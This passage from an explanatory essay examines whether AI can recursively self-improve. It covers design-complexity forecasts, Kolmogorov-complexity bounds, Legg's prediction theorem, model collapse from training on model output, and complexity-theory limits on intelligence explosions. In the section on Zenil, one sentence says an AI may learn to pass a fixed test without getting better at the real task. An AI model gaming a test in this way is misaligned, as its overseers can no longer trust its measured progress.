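The forecast also depends on the matrix's level of detail. McNerney and colleagues reproduce a matrix that divides a car's brake system into 13 components. A matrix that listed every screw and spring would generally give the same brakes a different design complexity, and so a different forecast. Trancik suggested in 2011 that the method was most useful for comparing technologies with similar components but different designs, such as two kinds of solar cell. The researcher can then use the same level of detail for both, and $\gamma$ is likely to be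 similar.

### Could the model be applied to AI?

No one seems to have calculated a design complexity for an AI system. Soon after MIT announced the research, a LessWrong post, *The greater a technology’s complexity, the more slowly it improves?*, asked whether the result might also hold for intelligence. It quoted Robin Hanson's view that minds resemble cities, which improve best by gradual change because their parts depend on one another so intricately. One commenter asked how far a modular design could avoid the slowdown. The discussion includes no estimate of $d$ for a mind or a program.

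An estimate for the trained network itself would be misleading. Changing one of a network's parameters can affect everything the network does, which suggests an enormous design complexity and almost no progress. But training calculates which way to adjust each parameter, then adjusts them all together, rather than redrawing them at random. Like the lock whose switches click when in the right position, this gives feedback that the model's blind inventors don't have.

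The model better fits the work of AI researchers, who change a training method or dataset, run an experiment and keep the change if it helps. Some changes are nearly independent, while others require researchers to readjust the rest of the system. A laboratory could record these dependencies in a matrix, but it would also need to count failed experiments, which companies rarely publish.

Recent economic models of AI progress use broader categories than a system's components. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers shortages of human labour, data and computing power as possible bottlenecks, but not dependencies between components. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) comes closer to the design model. It simulates research teams that can use AI for some decisions but not others, and varies how strongly the two sets depend on each other. These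 dependencies represent the structure of a research problem, not the design of an AI system.

An experience curve for AI would also need a measure of experience. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) compares the training of a language model to Wright's curve, with tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, in place of aircraft. But this comparison describes how a model's errors fall as it trains on more data, not how the cost of AI falls as companies produce more of it. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a 600-fold decline in price, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, but it plots prices against dates rather than cumulative output. A 600-fold fall in cost takes 600 times as much experience if $\gamma d^*$ is 1, and $600^3$, or 216 million, times as much if it is 3. Prices alone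 aren't enough to distinguish between these two cases without a count of the tokens produced. Even with that count, the calculation would treat a token from GPT-3 and one from a much better model as the same product.

### The complexity of a country's exports

In forecasts of national growth, by contrast, greater complexity predicts faster growth. In 2009 the economists César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann introduced the economic complexity index, which uses a country's exports to estimate its knowledge, since knowledge is hard to observe directly. A country needs many kinds of knowledge to make a jet engine but few to grow bananas. A product probably takes a lot of knowledge if only a few countries export it and those countries also make many other things.

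Let $M_{cp}$ be 1 if product $p$ has a larger share in country $c$'s exports than in world trade, and 0 otherwise. If $n_c$ is the number of such products for the country and $n_p$ the number of such countries for the product, the country's score $K_c$ and the product's score $Q_p$ satisfy

$$K_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_p M_{cp}Q_p, \qquad Q_p = \frac{\lambda}{n_p}\sum_c M_{cp}K_c$$

where $\lambda$ is a scaling constant. Each country's score is the average score of its products, and each product's score is proportional to the average score of its exporters. Giving every country the same score satisfies the equations but is useless, so the index uses the next solution and rescales it to have an average of zero.

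If jet engines score higher than shirts and bananas, averaging product scores ranks a country that exports only jet engines above one that exports all three, although the second country can do everything the first can and more. In 2012, Andrea Tacchella and colleagues proposed a rival measure called economic fitness, which adds up the scores of a country's products instead of averaging them. It also gives a product a low score if any country with low fitness exports it, because a product that such a country can export doesn't take much knowledge.

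The two sides also disagree about what the index measures. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) uses it as a stand-in for a country's capabilities, citing earlier theoretical work in which the index rises with capabilities. Farmer, who helped originate the design-complexity model, showed with two colleagues in 2019 that the index mathematically orders countries so that those with similar exports are close together. Rich countries tend to export similar things, so they end up near one end of the ordering. The index may therefore reflect knowledge, but it could also partly reflect income or anything else rich countries share.

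To separate the effects of the index and income, researchers usually include both in the same statistical model. *Optimizing Economic Complexity* (2025) does this for growth in income per person from 1999 to 2009 and from 2009 to 2019, and lets the effect of complexity depend on a country's initial income. *Across Time and (Product) Space* (2025) runs similar regressions for growth from 2006 to 2023 and compares the index with a new measure of capabilities. Both fit past growth, and a good fit is weaker evidence than an accurate forecast for years the researchers left out.

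The best-known forecasting success came in 2018, when Tacchella and colleagues used economic fitness to predict GDP growth more accurately than the International Monetary Fund, according to *Uncovering key predictors of high-growth firms via explainable machine learning* (2024). Their method forecasts a country's growth from how other countries grew after having similar income and fitness. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a comparison in which the method's errors were nearly independent of the IMF's. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts with independent errors reduces the typical error by about 29%, so the method could be useful even where it is no more accurate than the IMF's. The method works best for countries with complex economies, whose growth is smoother.

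This success doesn't extend to companies. The 2024 research on high-growth firms found that fitness did not strongly predict a firm's growth, and that the number of patents in the firm's main technologies was a more useful predictor. The economic complexity index also doesn't measure how fast the world as a whole is advancing, because its average is always zero. If every country doubled its knowledge and went on exporting the same products, the index would stay the same.

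## Can a program write a program more complex than itself?

If AI systems take over the engineering, one system could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. The mathematician John von Neumann expected machines to be capable of this above a critical size. In a passage quoted in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), he wrote that the process degenerates below that size, but that above it each machine could produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself".

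Some critics reply that algorithmic information theory rules this out. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, a message to a mailing list about the singularity, listed the objection that no computer can output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity than its own. A Twitter user called Anton later built a full argument on this idea, which the LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes and answers. In outline, Anton argues:

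1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world.
2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity.
3. A program that predicts more of the world must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity than one that predicts less.
4. To improve itself, a program would therefore have to print a program of higher complexity than its own.
5. No program can do that, so recursive self-improvement is impossible.

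The theorem behind Anton's conclusion is correct, apart from a small constant, but he wrongly assumes that a program that predicts better must be more complex.

### What a program can print

Let $K(p)$ be the length of the shortest program that does the same thing as program $p$. If $p$ prints another program $q$, then

$$K(q) \le K(p) + c$$

A comment on the LessWrong post sketches the proof that if a program $p$ prints a program $q$, then $q$ can be more complex than $p$ by at most a constant. The proof starts with the shortest program that does the same thing as $p$ and adds a routine that runs it, reads the program it prints, and runs that program too. The result does the same thing as $q$, so $K(q)$ is at most $K(p)$ plus the length of the routine. The same routine works for every $p$, so its length $c$ is constant. If $c$ is 1,000 bits, a program with a complexity of a million bits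 can't print one with a complexity above 1,001,000 bits.

The constant allows complexity to grow slowly. Peter de Blanc pointed this out in the discussion of Mahoney's message, in a post that McCabe (2008) quotes under the same title. Suppose each machine builds a copy of itself whose model number, stored in memory, is one higher than its own. Every copy is different, and only finitely many machines are no more complex than the original, so eventually a machine must build one more complex than itself.

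Applying the bound once per generation would allow $c$ extra bits each time, or a billion bits over a million generations. The real limit is far lower. If $P_1$ prints $P_2$, $P_2$ prints $P_3$ and so on, a program that contains $P_1$ and the number $n$ can work through the whole series until it reaches $P_n$. Writing down $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so

$$K(P_n) \lesssim K(P_1) + \log_2 n$$

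apart from a constant and a few bits to mark where the number ends. A million generations add about 20 bits, and a billion add about 30. All the program can gain in this way is a count of how many generations have passed.

### Mahoney's endless improvement

Mahoney gave a result of this kind in a draft paper in September 2008. According to Yampolskiy, the proof limits the complexity of the $n$th program to the order of $\log n$. He takes this to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

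But Mahoney defines improvement without reference to complexity. Each program's output gets a score, which keeps rising the longer the program runs. Roughly, one program improves on another if it reaches a higher score in the same time. A program is recursively self-improving if it starts an endless series in which each program prints one that improves on it.

The programs in such a series can become much more useful while their complexity hardly changes. Suppose the first program stores a thousand digits of pi, and each program calculates another thousand and stores them in its successor. After a million generations, the latest program can immediately print a billion digits, which the first would have needed a long time to calculate. Its Kolmogorov complexity is only about 20 bits higher, because it can be recreated by running the series again from the first program, given the number of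 generations, which takes about 20 bits to specify. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count the computation already done, which Bennett's logical depth tries to measure.

In a message that Denis (2008) quotes in *A model of RSI*, Mahoney soon noted that his definition didn't distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program that gives better output when it has more time. He proposed that recursive self-improvement should use only information available at the start, and that the program must have access to its goal and be able to test its own progress. Under these requirements, machine learning, human education and evolution don't count as recursive self-improvement.

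### How complex a good predictor must be

A theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gives some support to Anton's assumption that better prediction takes more complexity. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict each next digit, with no time limit. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

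For every predictor, there is a sequence on which all its guesses are wrong. A program can produce this sequence by running the predictor and always writing the opposite of its guess. Suppose a predictor starts by guessing 0 and after that guesses that each digit will repeat the one before. The opposite sequence is 101010..., which is an easy pattern to continue. The proof in the tradition of Putnam that no computable method can learn every computable pattern uses the same construction. Legg adds a bound on the sequence's complexity. Producing the sequence takes only the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence has a complexity of at most $K(p) + c$, the predictor's complexity plus a constant.

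Now suppose that $p$ can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to $n$ bits. The sequence that defeats $p$ can't be one of them, so its complexity must be more than $n$. But that complexity is also at most $K(p) + c$, so

$$K(p) > n - c$$

Legg also proves that a predictor only slightly longer than $n$ bits is enough. It contains $h$, the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that print digits forever. To guess the next digit, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits until $h$ of them have printed a digit in that position, then uses the digit from one whose output matches every digit so far. Writing down $h$ takes about $n$ bits. No program can calculate $h$ for every $n$, so the proof shows that the predictor exists but gives no general way to build it.

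Together with the output bound, Legg's theorem does limit one kind of self-improvement. If a program with a complexity of a million bits receives no data, none of its descendants in the first million generations can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1.1 million bits, unless the constants are unusually large. Anton's conclusion would follow if intelligence meant the ability to learn every sequence up to some complexity.

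Legg's theorem applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences that no one will ever encounter. A predictor that only has to work in a particular world can be much simpler than the sequences it learns. For example, a short program that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats the same random gigabyte forever, although that sequence has a complexity of about eight billion bits.

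### What no one can prove about a predictor

Legg connects his theorem to the incompleteness theorem of Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Suppose a program searches all proofs for one showing that a particular predictor can learn every sequence of up to $n$ bits, then prints that predictor. The search program contains only the axioms, the search procedure and the number $n$, so for large $n$ it is much shorter than $n$ bits. By the output bound, the predictor it prints must also have complexity well below $n$. But by Legg's theorem, the predictor needs a complexity of about $n$, so the search can never succeed.

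For large $n$, such predictors therefore exist, but no one can prove that any particular program is one of them. Legg estimates that this limit begins at around $n = 1{,}000$ for reasonable axioms and programming languages. He concludes that at some point the development of very general prediction algorithms must become mainly experimental.

A self-improving program that required a proof of this kind before adopting a successor would never adopt one. It could still prove narrower claims, such as that a new version gives the same answers in half as many steps, or it could compare the old and new versions by experiment.

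### Prediction in a finite universe

Sequences that require a complex predictor are also very slow to compute. Legg proves that a single fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose $n$th digit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute for all $n$ past some point. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard uses this result to argue that Legg's limit doesn't matter in the physical world.

Hibbard, in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, cites Seth Lloyd's estimates that the universe contains at most $10^{90}$ bits and has performed at most $10^{120}$ elementary operations. Since $2^{400}$ exceeds $10^{120}$, Hibbard concludes that Legg's fixed predictor can learn any sequence our universe can generate. If so, a short program is complex enough for every prediction problem that can arise in practice.

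That program is too slow to be practical, as Hibbard acknowledges. After reading $n$ digits, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and uses the first one that matches those digits to predict the next. By the 200th digit, it has to run about $2^{201}$ programs for $2^{201}$ steps each, or about $10^{121}$ steps in all. That is about ten times Lloyd's estimate of how many operations the universe has performed in its whole history. Hibbard leaves open whether any predictor is equally general and also fast enough to use.

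In Hibbard's finite universe, the limit on a predictor is computing time. A program could improve greatly by finding a faster method, even though its Kolmogorov complexity might not change.

### Better programs that are no more complex

The LessWrong post makes a related reply to Anton. An ideal reasoner can follow a short set of rules, while a worse one makes many specific mistakes, which take extra bits to describe. So the worse reasoner can easily have the higher Kolmogorov complexity.

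One commenter imagines two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measurements and draws straight lines between them. The second calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. The second program is more accurate and stores less.

Other commenters think Anton had in mind only the shortest program at each level of accuracy. A more accurate program cannot be shorter than the shortest one at a lower level, because it would also reach that lower level. But people would write the first self-improving AI, and it is unlikely to be the shortest possible program for its level. Its successors could therefore improve a great deal without becoming more complex.

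Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* finds the same gap when the argument is applied to mathematics. Solving every problem up to a certain complexity may require a program of about that complexity, but a more complex program won't necessarily solve more problems. Storing a million random bits in a program for it to recite on request raises its Kolmogorov complexity by about a million bits but teaches it nothing useful.

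DeepMind's AlphaZero improved greatly with almost no added complexity. In 2017 it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting from random moves and the rules of each game. After 44 million games of chess, it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. In principle, the rules, the training program, the number of games and a short seed for the random numbers determine the trained network. Playing 44 million games instead of one therefore adds only the 25 or so bits needed to write the larger number.

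Adding computers has a similar effect. McCabe observes that a billion PCs aren't much more complex than one PC, yet have far more capacity for thought. If they are identical, describing all of them takes only about 30 more bits than describing one.

| Change to a program | Added Kolmogorov complexity | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Stores a billion digits of pi, calculated over a million generations | about 20 bits | Immediate answers instead of a long calculation |
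| Plays 44 million games of chess against itself instead of one | about 25 bits | Enough skill to beat Stockfish |
| Runs on a billion identical PCs instead of one | about 30 bits | Up to a billion times as much computing |
| Stores a megabyte of random bits | about 8 million bits | Nothing useful |
| Reads a megabyte of new measurements | up to about 8 million bits | Depends on the measurements |

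Mahoney's 2008 list includes another argument against self-improvement, which is that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy gives this as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve a problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. Yudkowsky compares this reasoning to the idea that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. The proof works only if the program has unlimited time and all its successors' work counts as its own. If the answer is due in an hour, it matters whether the faster successor already exists.

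In his list, Mahoney applies the same reasoning to testing, arguing that a program would have to be as intelligent as its successor to recognise it as an improvement. But a chess program can play a thousand games against a new version and count the wins, even if it can't follow the new version's strategy. Testing is harder when there is no agreed score. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a system that is better at chess with one that is better at poker.

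Self-improvement can also stop for reasons unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity. Yampolskiy describes programs that make other programs faster and can be applied to their own code. The first pass might produce a gain of 20%, the next 3%, and after a few more this method would produce no further gains, though another method might.

### What a closed system can and can't learn

Yudkowsky accepts that the Kolmogorov complexity of a closed system, one that receives no information from outside after it starts, can't increase unless the system has a source of true randomness. But he imagines a 400-bit program that simulates an entire universe, in which life evolves, develops science and spreads between galaxies. The program produces everything the civilisation learns, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the whole is still only 400 bits. One human brain has a far higher complexity, because specifying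 that particular brain among all possible ones takes many more bits. Yet the civilisation would be far better at mathematics than that person.

Even this civilisation would have limits. Yudkowsky's example is the busy beaver problem, which concerns Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer. BB($n$) is the largest number of steps taken by any $n$-state Turing machine that eventually stops. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any closed system to find BB(100). Sensors probably wouldn't help, because the program would need some reason to trust an answer it couldn't check. He sees this limit, which is far beyond anything human mathematicians can do, as the real content of the theorems about closed systems.

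Facts about the outside world are different. No amount of thinking will tell a closed system the height of a particular mountain if its program doesn't already contain that information. A system that takes in data $d$ has a more generous bound,

$$K(q) \le K(p) + K(d) + c$$

so reading a one-megabyte file of measurements could add up to eight million bits, compared with 20 bits for a million generations without data. As McCabe notes, any real device receives input of huge complexity anyway. Mahoney gives an example in his list of arguments in favour of self-improvement. He estimates that the human brain can learn $10^9$ bits, starting from $10^7$ bits of genetic information. By that estimate, a person can learn about a hundred times as much as the genes contained.

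Modern AI systems learn from data, so they don't meet the condition of Mahoney's theorem. An AI that writes its successor can download new documents, run experiments and record the results. The bound would matter only if the supply of outside information stopped.

### Language models trained on their own output

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, argues that the supply would in effect stop if AI systems became fully autonomous. He considers a series of models in which each generation trains partly on text that the previous one produced. If $P$ is the distribution of real data and $Q_t$ is the distribution of the current model's output, the next model trains on samples from the mixture

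$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)Q_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the share of the training signal that comes from outside. Each new model tries to match this mixture as closely as it can. Zenil argues that if $\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero, the models degenerate in two ways.

One effect of training a model on another model's outputs is that rare things disappear. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand of the words a model produces, and the next model trains on a sample of a thousand words. The chance that the word doesn't occur in the sample is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If it doesn't occur and the new model copies the sample exactly, the new model will never use the word, and no later model can recover it without outside data.

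Errors also accumulate. Each round of training shifts the average of the model's output slightly at random. Without outside data to pull the average back, the shifts add up like the steps of a random walk, so after 100 rounds the typical drift is ten times the error of a single round. If 10% of the data in every round came from outside, the drift would level off at about 2.3 times that error.

This calculation assumes the error stays the same size in every round, but larger samples would reduce it. Suppose the number of samples grows as the square of the generation number, so that the 100th model trains on 10,000 times as many samples as the first. Even with no outside data, the typical drift would level off at about 1.3 times the error of the first round. Training a model on its own output therefore needn't destroy it, if there is enough computing power to produce the samples.

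It still wouldn't teach the model new facts about the world. Zenil cites the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data can't increase the information it contains about its source. The inequality leads to the same conclusion as the output bound for a closed system.

### Does autonomy remove outside feedback?

Zenil says his results don't rule out every form of recursive self-improvement. If the outside share stays above some fixed minimum, the models converge to the true distribution in the ideal case, where they can represent any distribution exactly. His case against a singularity therefore depends on the claim that greater autonomy reduces the outside share to zero.

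But he defines outside signal broadly, to include feedback from the environment, results from simulators and any output that an independent checker has verified. A laboratory run entirely by AI systems could have all of these without human involvement. Its programs would pass or fail their tests, and its experiments would succeed or fail, regardless of what its models had predicted.

AlphaZero was a closed system by the usual definition, because it received nothing from outside after it had the rules. Zenil's theorem doesn't apply to it, however, because the rules determined who won each game, regardless of the network's evaluations. A closed system can therefore keep improving if it contains a reliable way to check its own work.

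Zenil replies that AlphaZero depended on a perfect judge, and that none exists for open-ended subjects such as everyday reasoning. If the judge is another trained model, it can degenerate in the same way as the model it judges. If the judge is a simple fixed test, the AI may learn to pass the test without getting better at the real task. He concludes that his impossibility results hold wherever the truth isn't built into a formal environment that a computer can run.

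This objection mostly doesn't apply to mathematics and programming. A proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, and running a program shows whether it passes its tests. The tests may be incomplete, but they don't become easier to pass when the model's output changes. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* describes an early system of this kind. A short program prompts a language model several times for a better version of some code and keeps the version with the highest score. The researchers then had the program improve its own code in the same way.

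In other subjects, Zenil's objection is partly right. A model that trains on another model's judgments may well learn to exploit that model's weaknesses. But his theorem applies only if the outside signal vanishes, and an imperfect measurement is still a signal. Doctors learn from medical trials, for example, even though the results are noisy. Kinniment and colleagues also provide some evidence from current AI systems, which they found were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on tasks with checkable answers.

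Zenil proposes combining neural networks with a search for short programs that could have produced the data, so that the system learns mechanisms as well as correlations. This might help it draw better conclusions from the data it has. The output bound would still apply, because such a system is also a program.

### Information for an observer with limited time

Neither the output bound nor the data processing inequality accounts for how long a calculation takes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structural information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Whatever looks unpredictable to that observer counts as entropy. Effective complexity also separates an object's regularities from its random detail, but it doesn't limit the time available for finding the regularities.

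How random the second million binary digits of pi are depends on the observer. An observer who can calculate the digits can predict every one, but for an observer without the time or the method to do so, they are almost all entropy.

Chess endgames show how calculation could help with self-improvement. With enough time, a short program can work out the result of every position with only a few pieces left and store the results in a huge table. The table has low Kolmogorov complexity, because the rules of chess and the search program are enough to recreate it. But a network that can't run the search may still learn a great deal from the table, such as which pawn positions usually win. For this network, the calculation has turned information already contained in the rules into useful training data.

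An AI could do something similar by spending a long time on hard problems, checking the answers and training its successor to find such answers quickly. Kolmogorov complexity would hardly change, but the successor could learn considerably more structure. The extra structure need not make the successor better at any particular task, because epiplexity doesn't measure whether structure is relevant to that task. For example, a successor could learn a great deal about chess endgames without getting any better at designing AI systems.

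## Hard computational problems as a limit on machine intelligence

A self-improving program may have all the information it needs to solve a problem but not enough time to compute the solution. For many useful problems, the number of steps in the best known method grows so steeply with the problem's size that a faster computer hardly helps. Some critics of the singularity conclude that greater intelligence would hardly help either.

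The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits each of $n$ cities and returns to the start. The best known general method takes roughly $2^n$ steps. Suppose a computer can solve any case with 40 cities in an hour. Since $2^{10}$ is 1,024, a computer a thousand times faster can solve about 50 cities in an hour, and one a million times faster can solve about 60. If computers double in speed every two years, the number of cities they can handle in an hour grows by about one in that time.

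| Steps for a problem of size $n$ | Size a computer 1,000 times faster can solve in the same time |
|---|---|
| $n$ | $1{,}000n$ |
| $n^2$ | $32n$ |
| $n^3$ | $10n$ |
| $2^n$ | $n + 10$ |

The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, sets out the critics' argument as a series of steps before attacking it. In a shorter form:

1. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are computationally hard.
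2. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
3. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards.
4. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
5. AI systems will therefore make little difference, however intelligent they become.

### Naam's arithmetic

The novelist Ramez Naam applies this reasoning to the design of minds. Chemists can't solve the exact equations for molecules with more than a few electrons, and even their fastest approximate methods take time proportional to $N^2$. Naam argues that if designing a mind of intelligence $N$ also takes work proportional to $N^2$, self-improvement soon stalls. In the original version of his essay, which Gwern quotes, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor "only 70% as intelligent as itself".

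That figure is wrong. If the team's intelligence is 1 and the AI's is 2, then by Naam's rule, building the AI took $2^2$, or 4, units of work. If the AI works twice as fast as the team, it does 8 units in the same time, enough to build a mind of intelligence $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83, which is 41% more intelligent than the AI. The 70% seems to come from dividing $\sqrt{2}$ by 2, which would be correct if the team could only build a mind as intelligent as itself, but then it couldn't have built the AI.

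Naam corrected the figure in an updated version. The first successor is now 40% more intelligent than the AI, and the next is 19% more intelligent than the first. The series levels off at 4, twice the AI's intelligence, because under his rule a mind of intelligence 4 does 16 units of work in the time available, just enough to build another mind of intelligence 4.

The ceiling depends on the assumptions that every generation has the same amount of time, uses the same hardware and designs its successor from scratch. In the table, a period is the time the team took to build the first AI.

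| Assumptions | Intelligence of the first AI and its successors |
|---|---|
| Naam's three assumptions | 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7, never more than 4 |
| Each design builds on the last one | 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8, rising by nearly 2 each time |
| Computing power doubles every generation | 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| Each generation works until it can double its intelligence | 2, 4, 8, 16, after 2, 4 and 8 more periods |

Changing any one of the assumptions removes the ceiling. The assumption of starting from scratch is the least realistic, since developers reuse code, data and training methods. Gwern also points out that an AI could match its own intelligence with almost no effort by copying itself. In a second post, Naam acknowledged that his figures leave out general improvements in hardware.

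One theoretical reason to doubt that building on earlier work helps is that having the best solution to one problem doesn't always make it easier to find the best solution to a slightly different one, as Yampolskiy notes in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. A company that knows the shortest route through 1,000 cities may have to start again to find the shortest route when it adds another city. But it can easily get a good route by inserting the new city where it adds the least distance. Similarly, an AI's successor only has to be better than the AI, not the best possible.

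Naam also offers evidence from Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. This feedback has helped sustain Moore's law, but the doubling time has stayed roughly constant. The example shows that feedback needn't cause runaway growth. It is weaker evidence about AI systems that do the research themselves, because Intel's engineers didn't think any faster when its processors improved.

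### Slowing, exponential and singular growth

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out which kinds of feedback lead to which kinds of growth. He starts with an equation that economists often use. If $A$ is an AI's capability, it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

where $k$ is a constant. If $r$ is 1, growth is exponential. If $r$ is less than 1, the percentage growth rate falls as capability rises. If $r$ is more than 1, growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at a finite date.

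Naam's assumption implies a value of $r$. Suppose each design builds on the last, and designing a mind of intelligence $A$ takes $A^p$ units of work in total. A small increase in intelligence then requires work proportional to $A^{p-1}$, while the AI works at a rate proportional to $A$. Dividing the AI's rate of work by the work required gives $A^{2-p}$, so $r = 2 - p$.

| Total work for a mind of intelligence $A$ | $r$ | Growth on fixed hardware |
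|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{A}$ | 1.5 | Singular |
| $A$ | 1 | Exponential |
| $A^{1.5}$ | 0.5 | In proportion to $t^2$ |
| $A^2$ | 0 | In proportion to $t$ |
| $A^3$ | −1 | In proportion to $\sqrt{t}$ |

Naam is therefore right that, on fixed hardware, intelligence can't grow exponentially if the work rises faster than in proportion to intelligence. But if the work grows as $N^2$, as in his example, intelligence still grows steadily. If each extra unit of intelligence doubled the work, which he also considers possible, intelligence would grow only as the logarithm of time.

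The equation treats improvement as continuous, although an AI has to finish a successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time. An infinite rise by a finite date requires infinitely many rounds before that date, so the generation times must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. In Solomonoff's example they do, because each is half as long as the last. If they were one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, they would still shrink towards zero, but their sum would be infinite and there would be no singularity.

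If every round of improvement takes at least a month, there can be no singularity, however much each round adds. Growth could still be faster than exponential, for example if capability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Ord thinks such a minimum time is likely. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making technology could take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up as AI took over the research, settle into a faster exponential and eventually level off.

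Even if a singularity is impossible, progress could still be very fast. If AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year. Measurements over a limited period can't settle whether a singularity is coming, because the answer depends on returns at levels of capability that no system has reached.

### Walsh, Yampolskiy and Wiedermann

Walsh predicted in 2016 that AI would exceed human intelligence in 30 or 40 years, but without exponential growth. He argues partly that even exponentially faster computers can't keep up with a problem that requires computation that grows faster than exponentially. No amount of speed helps with an undecidable problem, such as whether a given program will ever stop, because no program can answer it correctly in every case. He also argues that returns diminish. If the first improvement adds half the original intelligence and each later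 one adds half as much as the one before, the total never quite doubles.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies that diminishing gains can still add up without limit. If successive improvements add a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the original intelligence, the total eventually passes any level. But it grows slowly, and a million such improvements would make the system only about 14 times as intelligent as it was at the start. Gains that add up without limit and gains that approach a finite total are both mathematically possible, and only evidence about real AI systems can show whether either pattern describes them well.

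Yampolskiy also replies that a superintelligent system doesn't need to solve undecidable problems, because there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. He is less convincing when he suggests that quantum computers avoid most of the limits. A quantum computer can't solve undecidable problems, and Aaronson warns in the heading of his blog, where he posted *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly by trying every solution in parallel.

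Yampolskiy's earlier paper on the limits of self-improvement was closer to Walsh's view. It relies on the distinction between P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP, the problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Checking that a route is shorter than 10,000 km only takes adding up the distances, but finding such a route may be much harder. The travelling salesman problem and 3-SAT are among the hardest problems in NP, because an efficient method for either would give an efficient method for all the others. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no such method exists. In that case, Yampolskiy wrote, some problems will remain only approximately solvable, and better solutions will come from more hardware, "not higher intelligence".

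The last step of the argument doesn't follow, because a better method can save an enormous amount of work and still take exponential time. There are about 60 million billion routes through 20 cities. A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 finds the shortest in about 400 million steps, by storing the best route through each smaller group of cities and reusing it. A computer that checked every route would need to be more than a hundred million times faster to finish as quickly.

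The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann placed the limit much higher. As Yampolskiy summarises his work, cognitive systems form an infinite hierarchy, with human-level intelligence no higher than a class called $\Sigma_2$. This class includes some undecidable questions, such as whether a program stops on only finitely many inputs. Wiedermann expects future machines to solve the problems humans can solve much faster and more reliably, but not to rank higher in the hierarchy.

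Even if this is correct, it allows enormous differences in ability, because Wiedermann's hierarchy ignores time. Gwern compares a human with an ant that has billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks. Perhaps such an ant could eventually understand human civilisation, but no real ant will. A machine that did a century of human research in a day could be at the same level of the hierarchy as the researchers it replaced.

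### Hard problems that computers solve anyway

Computational complexity usually describes the worst case. A single very hard case at each size is enough to make a problem count as hard, even if nearly all the cases people care about are easy. Walsh acknowledges this, and Gwern makes it his main reply.

Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, for example. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits, and a method that always took $2^n$ steps for $n$ cities would not finish in any practical amount of time. The programs that solve such cases use features of the particular map to rule out vast numbers of routes at once.

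An approximate answer takes much less work. One simple method starts with any route, removes two of its links and reconnects the pieces the other way round, keeping the change if the route gets shorter. This removes places where the route crosses itself. By 2007, according to Gwern, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. That is less than 5 km on a journey of 10,000 km. The researchers could establish this limit without knowing the shortest route, because an easier calculation gives a length that no route can be shorter than.

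Programs can solve some very large cases of hard logic problems like 3-SAT. Gwern cites a planning program that solved one with 1.46 million variables and 141.54 million clauses (the conditions the variables must satisfy). People can also avoid a hard problem altogether. For example, a company can put barcodes on a warehouse floor instead of giving its robots human-level vision.

The critics' argument is stronger for problems whose typical cases are hard, as well as their worst cases. Suppose an attacker can break a code only by trying every key. A key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, so adding ten bits offsets a thousandfold increase in computer speed. Gwern answers that intelligence agencies have other options, such as stealing keys or planting flaws in the software.

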